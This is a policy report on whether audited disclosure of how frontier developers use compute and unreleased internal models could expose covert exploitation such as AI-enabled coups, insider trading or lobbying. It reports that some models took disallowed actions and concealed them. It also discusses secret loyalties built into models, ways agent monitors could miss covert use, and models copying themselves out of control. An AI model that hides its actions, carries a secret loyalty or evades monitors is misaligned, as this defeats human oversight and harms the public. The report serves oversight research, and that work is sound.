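# Reporting how frontier AI developers use their computing power and internal models, as a check on covert exploitation

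## Unreleased models, computing power and the fear of covert use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They run unreleased models, and outsiders cannot observe how they use the computing power behind those models. Some researchers propose that developers regularly report how much computing power they devote to each use, and which internal models they use for it. Most of the detailed proposals aim to slow AI development down or to manage accidents with AI systems. The same reports might also help against covert exploitation, in which a developer's leaders, staff or partners secretly use its models to gain money, influence or power. Whether they would help depends first on what computing power and internal models developers have to report.

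### Compute and how to count it

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Frontier developers get most of it from specialised chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units). The basic unit of a compute record is the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day deliver 24,000 GPU-hours.

An hour on a new chip gets far more done than an hour on an old one, so analysts convert AI chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (launched in 2022) that would match their performance. A chip with three times the H100's performance counts as three. The conversion is a little rough, since chips differ in memory as well as speed. A developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s has at most 876 million H100-hours available in a year of 8,760 hours. A thousandth of that total would keep 100 H100s busy all year, so covert use could take up a share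 small enough to be mistaken for a rounding error.

Some of the compute goes to training, which sets a model's internal numbers (its weights) using enormous amounts of data. Some goes to experiments, the smaller runs and tests that researchers use to learn what works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the final training run accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier developers have many plausible ideas to try, and finding out which ones work at scale is expensive. A reporting rule that counted only final training runs would therefore miss most of the compute that goes into research.

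The rest goes to inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer's own staff, experiments and agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). These categories overlap with capabilities research, which covers all work that makes models more capable. For example, an agent that writes training code for the next model is doing inference that is also capabilities research. A developer's compute allocation, the shares of its compute that go to each kind of use, therefore depends partly on how the developer defines the categories.

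Outsiders can estimate the size of these fleets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI does this for the largest frontier developers, based on its analysis of disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and the data centres themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. A developer could rent some of the remaining capacity as hidden compute, meaning compute that it uses but leaves out of its records.

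An estimate of a chip fleet cannot show how the chips were used. That requires a usage log, which records who ran a given workload, when, on which chips and model, and on what data. Where such logs exist, developers keep them inside the company.

### Why developers use models before the public does

A developer usually finishes training a model some time before customers can use it. In the meantime, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and finds the chips to run it for customers. Its own staff have little reason to wait for this work to finish before using the model. An internally deployed model is one in use inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. If the public cannot use it, it is an unreleased model.

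Months can pass between a model's development and its release. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of the fear of covert use and gives two examples. Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 3.5 between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it by mid-April 2025. At that time no rule required developers to publish what their internal models could do, though later laws have begun to narrow this gap in disclosure.

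Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about six weeks after staff began using it. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, dates the first internal use to 24 February. Before that, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes wide use within the company for research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent. Staff may also have access to a version that customers never get, since the system card mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

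### The threat model: loyal workforces, secret loyalties, exclusive access

In a paper published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Such AI was well beyond the systems available when they wrote in April 2025, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

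They start from the premise that seizing power has always required other people's cooperation. Davidson explained this to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the leader of a military coup has to convince them that everyone else has already gone along with it. A head of state who dismantles democracy from within needs officials to carry out orders and a story that supporters can rally behind. All of these people can refuse, and in a healthy democracy they mostly do.

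AI could remove that check. If AI systems replace soldiers, civil servants and engineers, and obey whoever leads the institution, the leader no longer needs anyone's consent. Forethought does not expect such obedience by default and foresees heavy pressure for systems that follow the law. But it worries that leaders have real authority, that correct behaviour is hard to specify when laws and orders conflict, and that a crisis would cut scrutiny short. In one of its scenarios, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff. Management wins the argument on productivity grounds, and the system then carries out anything legal, including steps that make a later coup possible.

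A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. In this scenario, the executive orders openly obedient research agents to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, and eventually some descendant is used in government offices or military hardware. Davidson told Filan that it might be enough for 10% of systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

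Forethought concedes that, in 2025, nobody could easily have done this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing, because the training took a lot of human technical work and the resulting deception was crude. Detection methods will also improve. The argument depends on whether auditors can keep up with a developer whose AI is better than theirs, and whether they can inspect the model's internals and training data.

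Exclusive access to the strongest models is the danger most directly tied to computing power, and it does not depend on armies using AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers. Each developer might limit its strongest models to a few people for security reasons, while its chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access. A short head start could also matter more than it does now. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in four months.

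More compute at inference time gives better results from the same model. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1, whose score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% with extra inference compute. Someone who can use far more chips therefore has an advantage over others with the same model, and senior figures have a lot of say over who gets chips.

Anthropic made this kind of decision publicly with Mythos Preview. It found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. Its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. The company later invited about 150 more, according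 to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic had a good reason for caution and acted openly, but it alone decided who got access.

Most of Forethought's scenarios end with a coup, and a sceptic can fairly object that they depend on a series of assumptions. Covert exploitation on a smaller scale requires far fewer assumptions. Someone who has a model two months before the rest of the market could profit from it even if it doesn't surpass every human strategist.

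### What Forethought recommends

Forethought advises AI developers to write rules against helping with coups into their model specs (the documents that describe how a model ought to behave), audit models for secret loyalties, and secure their systems even against their own senior executives. It also recommends that developers give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities and share information about those capabilities, their model specs and how they use their compute. It says governments should make these measures compulsory through procurement terms, regulation and legislation.

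If outsiders can see who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, it becomes "easier for other actors to notice illegitimate behaviour" and to step in. Forethought considers this especially important for AI research and military work, where it wants the information to go to trusted outsiders, with redacted versions for the public. Those outsiders would include officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Forethought also wants a significant number of the developer's own employees to see the information. Independent auditors would need deep enough access to confirm that it is accurate and that the redactions are justified. A regular report of compute allocation that an outside auditor has checked is called verified compute allocation disclosure.

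The passage is thin as a design because it settles no units, categories or reporting interval, which the more detailed proposals have to supply. GPU-hours also cover only one of the three things it calls for, the "how much". The "who" and "for what" have to come from usage logs. Forethought does want developers to log activity and review it against each user's role and duties. For AI research, it suggests requiring sign-off from more people on projects that need a lot of compute.

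One objection is that a leader powerful enough to exploit the company's models could also stop the reports. Forethought grants that such a leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It answers that some of them, such as government oversight, are outside any one leader's control, and that people may only think of seizing power once they see a clear opening. The second point is a reasonable guess about psychology. If the reports suddenly stopped, outsiders who had been reading them could also take that as a warning.

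### What covert use might look like

In AI research, covert use would look from a distance like the company's normal work. An executive could order a private training run that produces a model without safeguards, or have agents build a secret loyalty into the next release. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models to study them, as its risk update describes, and Forethought accepts that rules could not easily separate such research from abuse.

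Forethought is mostly concerned with political power, but its argument can be extended to trading. A few insiders could run an unreleased model over company filings, news and price data, then trade on its forecasts through a private account. A model with strong hacking skills could also give them inside information. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by the time it was announced, and someone who knows whose product is about to need an emergency fix could trade before the market finds out. Either scheme might need very little compute.

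A developer could use an unreleased model to lobby by having it draft amendments, work out what would persuade each legislator, and write to all of them in different voices. Companies already lobby openly, so only the developer's undisclosed advantage and, perhaps, the sender's identity would be covert. Forethought mentions that a leading developer might lobby for restrictions on its competitors to extend its lead. Forethought is also unsure how far AI will surpass people at persuasion and political judgement.

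Government work also creates a risk of misuse by people outside the company. A head of state or senior official could obtain a powerful model on national security grounds and use it against political opponents, through surveillance, propaganda or a search for weak points in constitutional safeguards. The developer might be a willing partner or might know very little about the use, particularly under zero data retention, a contract term under which it does not store the customer's prompts and outputs.

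### Leaders, staff and the AI agents themselves

Forethought is most worried about covert use by company leaders. They can claim unrestricted access, they influence who gets compute, and they could replace the employees who might otherwise object. They also approve what the company tells outsiders, so the reliability of a report on their own conduct depends on its auditor.

A small group of staff acting without the leaders' knowledge is a different problem. Forethought lists senior employees among those who might insert a secret loyalty into a model, and notes that code review fails if one conspirator writes the code and another approves it. In this case the leaders have good reason to want accurate logs, and they could use internal records to catch the culprits before any outsider saw a report.

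Forethought's case about both leaders and staff rests on motive and opportunity. Its examples are invented, such as Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project and has every new system made loyal to himself. They do not show that anyone at a developer has done such a thing, but covert use is secret by definition, so a lack of reports doesn't mean it hasn't happened.

Unauthorised action by AI agents is better documented. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports rare cases in which its models took clearly disallowed actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide those actions deliberately. The risk update links this misconduct to the models' efforts to complete difficult tasks, and Anthropic does not believe that the model has dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the findings carry some weight because admitting them is against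 its interest. The update also assesses how a model might copy itself out of the company's control or keep running inside the company without permission, but it does not cover intentional misuse by people.

In a usage log, an AI agent secretly working for someone would look much like one misbehaving on its own. An investigator would still have to find out whether anyone had told it what to do.

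## What developers report now: legal summaries and figures they choose to publish

Developers keep their usage logs private but report a few things about their internal models. California requires the largest developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice partly overlaps with these laws. Most other reporting is voluntary, including the figures Anthropic published in September 2026 on how it divides its research compute.

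Some people in industry and government would keep roughly the current arrangement, in which developers file the summaries that the law requires and decide for themselves what else to publish.

### Who holds this view, and why

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace their work safely on their own, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted AI labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. All four were discussing the speed and safety of AI development, so their views on compute reports are an inference.

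Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The executives were from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

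Companies could sign it without agreeing that voluntary measures are enough, a view Anthropic once came close to holding. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required developers to publish their safety plans and system cards, with redactions for trade secrets and 30 days to correct a violation, but not to report compute or internal use. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks for regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

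There is a decent case for waiting to fix reporting categories in law. Nobody has settled how to measure what happens inside a developer, so a law written now might require figures that mean little in a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, on the blog astrangeattractor, proposes a set of metrics for AI's part in AI research but acknowledges that no single metric tracks it perfectly. It also describes some of the metrics as too sensitive to publish and suggests showing those only to governments or auditors.

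*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the same problem from the government's side. Lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California responded by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which can inform stricter rules later.

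Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to Anthropic's September figures on research compute. No law made the company publish them, and they are more specific than anything California requires.

California's legislature credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that under this voluntary system not all of them report consistently or fully enough. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

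### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which California enacted on 29 September 2025. The law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

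These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they assess the risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also describe how they review those assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The duty to protect weights is relevant to secret loyalties because staff who quietly retrained a model to give it one would be modifying its weights without authority, though an executive who ordered the retraining might be able to call it authorised.

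Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summary, and the public cannot get it through a records request. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

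Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Amendments also removed a provision on risk assessments for internally used models. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

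SB 53 does not require developers to report how much computing power they use or how they divide it. The law mentions computing power as a training threshold and in a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original version defined large developers by their compute, and the amendment switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The thresholds are now the same as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

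New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to send their summaries of internal-use risk every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. As in California, the report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The attorney general enforces the act, and private individuals cannot sue under it.

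The Carnegie report counts Illinois, whose bill is SB 315, alongside New York as a state that has taken up California's approach.

The most useful guide to the European rules is *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), in which Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compare them with the two state laws and a bill in the US Congress. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies that sign it can comply.

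The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper do not think that exemption should extend to a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development. Developers must give European regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, along with reports of any serious incidents.

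None of the legal duties that Kwon and Casper describe requires a developer to report how much compute it uses for each purpose. The EU code comes closest, because a rise in a model's inference compute can oblige its developer to reassess the risks, though the developer decides whether the rise is large enough to matter.

### The missing federal duty

No single US federal law specifically targets developers of highly capable AI, as CNA explained on 16 September 2026. General laws apply once something has gone wrong. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

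In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer to a compute report. It would have required developers to report quarterly on their largest training runs and computing clusters, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. Even if finalised, it would not have covered private trading on a few hundred chips, because it applied only to large training runs and clusters.

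In summer 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised the scheme for relying on terms it did not clearly define, such as "state-of-the-art capabilities", and called its treatment of internal deployment bizarre.

### How much covert use the laws would catch

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which California defines narrowly. A single incident has to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". New York's definition follows California's.

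Most of the covert uses in this report's threat model fall outside that definition. An insider who trades on an unreleased model's forecasts is overseeing the model, so the clause on crimes without human oversight does not apply. The law also excludes lost share value from property damage, so even a large fraud on investors might not count. Lobbying doesn't resemble any of the listed harms, and the definition exempts lawful activity by the federal government. A model with a secret loyalty might count as having escaped its developer's control, but probably not if the developer's chief executive had ordered the loyalty.

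A developer could therefore file an accurate summary every quarter without mentioning any of these activities. This isn't a flaw in the law, which was written to prevent accidents and mass-casualty attacks. But to expose covert exploitation, reporting would need either a wider definition of risk or records that don't depend on how risk is defined.

Kwon and Casper find three further gaps that would matter even if the definition were wider. One, which they call scope ambiguity, is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to "extensive" internal use without specifying whether that depends on how long a company uses a model, how many staff use it, or how much they rely on it. The federal bill they studied, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model the developer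 kept in its custody.

The laws also leave a gap because they require checks at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools in February. By March it may be able to do much more. If each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company need not disclose any of them until the next quarterly summary, and perhaps not even then.

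The gap most relevant to covert use is what Kwon and Casper call information asymmetry. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all notice things about it. Regulators get no such signals about an internal model, and they cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what those models can do, or who is using them. New York will have a register of large developers, which California lacks, but it won't list their internal models. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Regulators never see normal operations, so they have no baseline for spotting unusual ones.

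Kwon and Casper worked from the wording of the laws and don't claim to have found a company exploiting the gaps in them. They also note that closing the gaps with a strict line between research and deployment could burden legitimate experiments.

In the Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, whereas Kwon and Casper find that neither state law provides a way to verify the summaries. The text of SB 53 supports Kwon and Casper on the summaries. It bans materially false statements about risk, protects staff who report dangers, and requires developers to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's systems or demand its logs. The Carnegie report itself calls for California to strengthen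 the evaluation and assessment of AI models. Its contributors include people who now work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the summaries, so they know the subject well and have some stake in it.

### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

Public tests of a model cannot show how much it speeds up AI development, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the evidence must come from inside the companies. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

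Anthropic measures automation on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. They led or collaborated with staff on more than 90% of it, and none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages.

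In August, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

A separate offline monitor reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of the most serious. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that the offline monitor flags one or two records in every thousand. Staff therefore see roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and a far smaller share of all transcripts. The system may still work well, but it relies heavily on AI to judge the agents' behavior.

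The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was about 12%.

Two things lower these numbers. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reported that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, and called the result conservative for that reason. Anthropic also noted that safety research generally needs less compute than training very large models. A developer can therefore have a large safety team and still devote a low share of its compute to safety.

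The safety share a developer reports depends heavily on the counting rule. If a developer uses 100 GPU-hours for research, of which 6 serve only safety and 20 serve safety and capability equally, it would report a safety share of 6% under Anthropic's rule. If it split the shared hours evenly, it would report 16% for the same work. Readers cannot compare two developers' percentages unless both use the same rule.

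Even professional reporters can mistake what a percentage measures. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, described the 6% to 12% as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". Mint and the Indian Express described it as the share of AI research compute that went to safety work. Research compute is only part of Anthropic's total, and safety work includes more than monitoring.

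### What Anthropic's figures leave out

The compute figures cover only AI research, not models working for the company's finance, legal or policy staff, or for a government customer. If executives had an unreleased model draft lobbying material or predict share prices, that compute would fall outside both percentages. The figure for agents is similarly limited, since it covers only research and engineering on one platform.

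Covert use within research would be nearly as hard to detect. If a developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s devotes half of them to research, that half delivers 8.4 million GPU-hours a week. A private project running on 100 of those chips would use 16,800 GPU-hours, or 0.2%. A safety share of 6% would still round to 6% whether the project's owner labelled it safety work or capabilities research.

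The monitoring figures reflect actual conduct more closely, but the monitors behind them were designed for a different problem. Anthropic describes monitors that look for immediate threats and for troubling behaviour that builds up across many agents. They could well stop an agent that breaks into a system, but an agent carrying out an executive's improper request may do nothing that looks wrong, particularly if each step is ordinary research or writing. The monitors might still record the request, and an outsider with access to those records could learn far more from them than from the published totals.

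One week is also a small sample. A developer that picks the week can pick a favourable one, and some projects last only days, so they could fall outside it. There is no evidence that Anthropic picked a favourable week, and it plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would make it harder to keep doing so.

For now, readers largely have to trust Anthropic's figures. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like these. METR, which evaluates AI models, has already questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

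He also relays complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, one of its critics. Calvin objects that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Calvin also objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's published policy is that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and Calvin complains partly that the draft fell short of this. Depending on its final wording, such a bill could weaken or replace the quarterly summaries.

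### Other developers

The day before Anthropic published its measurements, OpenAI announced that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six such reports. These reports are useful for studying accidents, and a covert project that went badly wrong might appear in one. But they describe individual events, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's compute shares.

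Outside estimates could help an auditor judge whether a developer's reported total is plausible. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute had grown over the year to the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their compute faster than the world's supply was growing. Such estimates cannot show how Google, Meta or xAI splits its compute between products, research and everything else.

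Developers track these splits internally, at least in part, because teams compete for chips. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon left for OpenAI. A company that can move chips between projects must have some record of who has them. The shared categories that would let outsiders read such records are still immature.

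Anthropic has at least defined and counted by a few categories of its own, which slightly weakens the argument based on immature methods. But under the voluntary approach, each developer still chooses whether to publish, which counting rule to use and which week to report. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report regularly on all their compute and let outside auditors check the results.

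## The case for public, audited accounts of all compute

Lifland wants developers to report on all of their compute because he wants AI development to slow down. In a post published on 10 November 2026 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, he calls verified compute allocation disclosures the first step towards "pacing", which means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. A week later, two of the blog's other contributors, Dean and Larsen, published a design. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) describes what a developer should log, how it should sort the log and what it should publish. Dean and Larsen also want to slow AI down.

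A developer that followed the posts' design would keep a record of every job on every chip, including jobs on unreleased models, and an outsider would check it. This makes the design relevant to covert exploitation, although neither post was written for that purpose or deals with secret trading, lobbying or seizures of power.

### Why a slowdown would need these accounts

Larsen and Dean (2026, blog version) argue that there are two ways to slow AI development. One is to cut inputs such as chips for training and experiments, or the labour of human or automated researchers. The other is to impose a safeguard that makes the same chips and labour produce less progress, such as a ban on "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in strings of numbers instead of readable words. Either way, a developer could obey the rule on the chips that inspectors know about and break it on the rest.

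Lifland considers a rule that would make developers wait several months before their own staff could use a new model. An auditor would have to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs and check that no internal job was running the restricted model. The auditor would also have to check that the developer wasn't getting its research done through a model it had released to customers, or through a competitor's model, and bringing the results back in. These checks would be of little use if the developer had chips the auditor didn't know about. An auditor who did the whole job would therefore end up with an account of all the developer's compute, even though the rule doesn't mention compute.

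Hidden compute would also undermine rules about safety measures. If the law required monitors on AI agents, a developer could run agents without them on compute it hadn't disclosed. The law would also need a consequence for developers that don't comply, perhaps a ban on training runs above a certain size until they do, and someone would have to confirm that no data centre was carrying one out. Auditors would therefore have to confirm both that the compute they can see is used as the developer claims and that the developer has no other compute.

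This argument applies to slowdowns "less extreme than shutting off the GPUs", since an inspector can tell that a data center has shut down without knowing what it used to run. Lifland rates his confidence as medium and wavers between calling the accounts necessary and highly desirable. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a regulator might be able to delay large training runs without them.

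He replies that delaying only training runs would work badly. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms and data during the delay, and the unused improvements would build up into what he calls a software overhang. China might steal the improvements, or they might spread in other ways, and progress could come in a burst when training resumed. To prevent the overhang, a regulator would also have to limit everyday experiments, which are much harder to spot from outside than one enormous training run.

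Some people would slow AI only if it became dangerous. Lifland calls this conditional pacing, as opposed to, say, a flat cap that holds research to 10% of compute. Fist, Khan and colleagues, mostly from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose a version of it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would have the government specify in advance when automated AI research poses severe risks. If developers crossed that line, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs, and they worry that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies. But this kind of rule works only if the records already exist when developers reach the threshold, and their recommendations begin with giving the government and the public a better view of automated AI research.

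The argument for publishing the accounts is weaker than the argument for auditing them, and Lifland considers public disclosure ideal but not strictly required. Larsen and Dean value it because a company that slows down needs its competitors to believe that it has. Competitors who believe it may slow down too, and a process that companies had already tested would make later regulation quicker to write. For catching covert exploitation, the reason to publish would be the one Forethought gives, that more outsiders could notice something wrong.

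The argument about hidden compute mostly applies to covert exploitation too. Like a slowdown, a ban on using unreleased models for private gain restricts what chips are used for, and a developer could break it on chips that nobody counts. But small errors in the accounts wouldn't undermine a slowdown, which depends on where most of the compute goes, whereas a trading scheme could use so little compute that those errors would hide it.

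### What the log would record

Dean and Larsen want each developer to keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus other fields that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who ran it | Model | Data | Full transcript | Whether the output feeds into training | Links to other entries |
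|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | No | Code and datasets | No | No | Jobs and agents that it started, and the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's key or login | Yes | Amount of text | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes | None |
| Internal inference | Key | Yes | Amount of text | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes | Research jobs that it launched |
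| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Yes | Amount of text | Yes, unless the text it checks is under zero data retention | No | The jobs that it monitors |

A key here is a code that identifies the account behind a request. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

One sample entry records an employee's training job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on a recent Nvidia system, along with the script and the collection of web data. Others show customers using models labelled m5 and m5-mini, and an internal key that has put 6.2 million tokens through m6-preview, which appears to be a model customers don't have yet. No current law gives an outsider the company's total use of an unreleased model in a given fortnight, but an auditor could calculate it from entries like these and see which accounts had used the model.

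The links matter most when AI agents do the work. Suppose an employee asks an agent for something, the agent launches three experiments, and one of the experiments starts more agents. Links between these jobs, which the log would otherwise show as separate, would let an investigator trace an odd experiment back to the agent that launched it and then read the transcript to find the original request. That would help investigators tell an agent that misbehaved on its own from one that followed instructions, which usage logs without links leave unclear.

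The table has gaps. Research jobs have no model field, so if staff used one to retrain an existing model, an auditor would have to work out which model from the code and datasets. The exception for zero data retention covers internal inference as well as customers. Where it applies, the log still records the key, the model and the amount of text, but not what the user asked for.

### From a log to a set of percentages

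A developer would then reduce this database to a few numbers. It would first convert GPU-hours on different chips into H100-equivalents, and the conversion rate it chooses can change the result. Suppose a developer does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 200,000 H100s. If a new chip counts as three H100s, research takes 60% of the compute. If it counts as two, research takes 50%, even though the work is the same. Both rates might be defensible, because a chip can be three times as fast at one kind of work and only twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen ask developers to publish the rates they use.

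Next, the developer uses AI and human reviewers to sort every job into capabilities research or something else. Capabilities research includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Anthropic used much the same rule for the research figures it published in September, so those figures could be compared with the developer's accounts, at least on this point.

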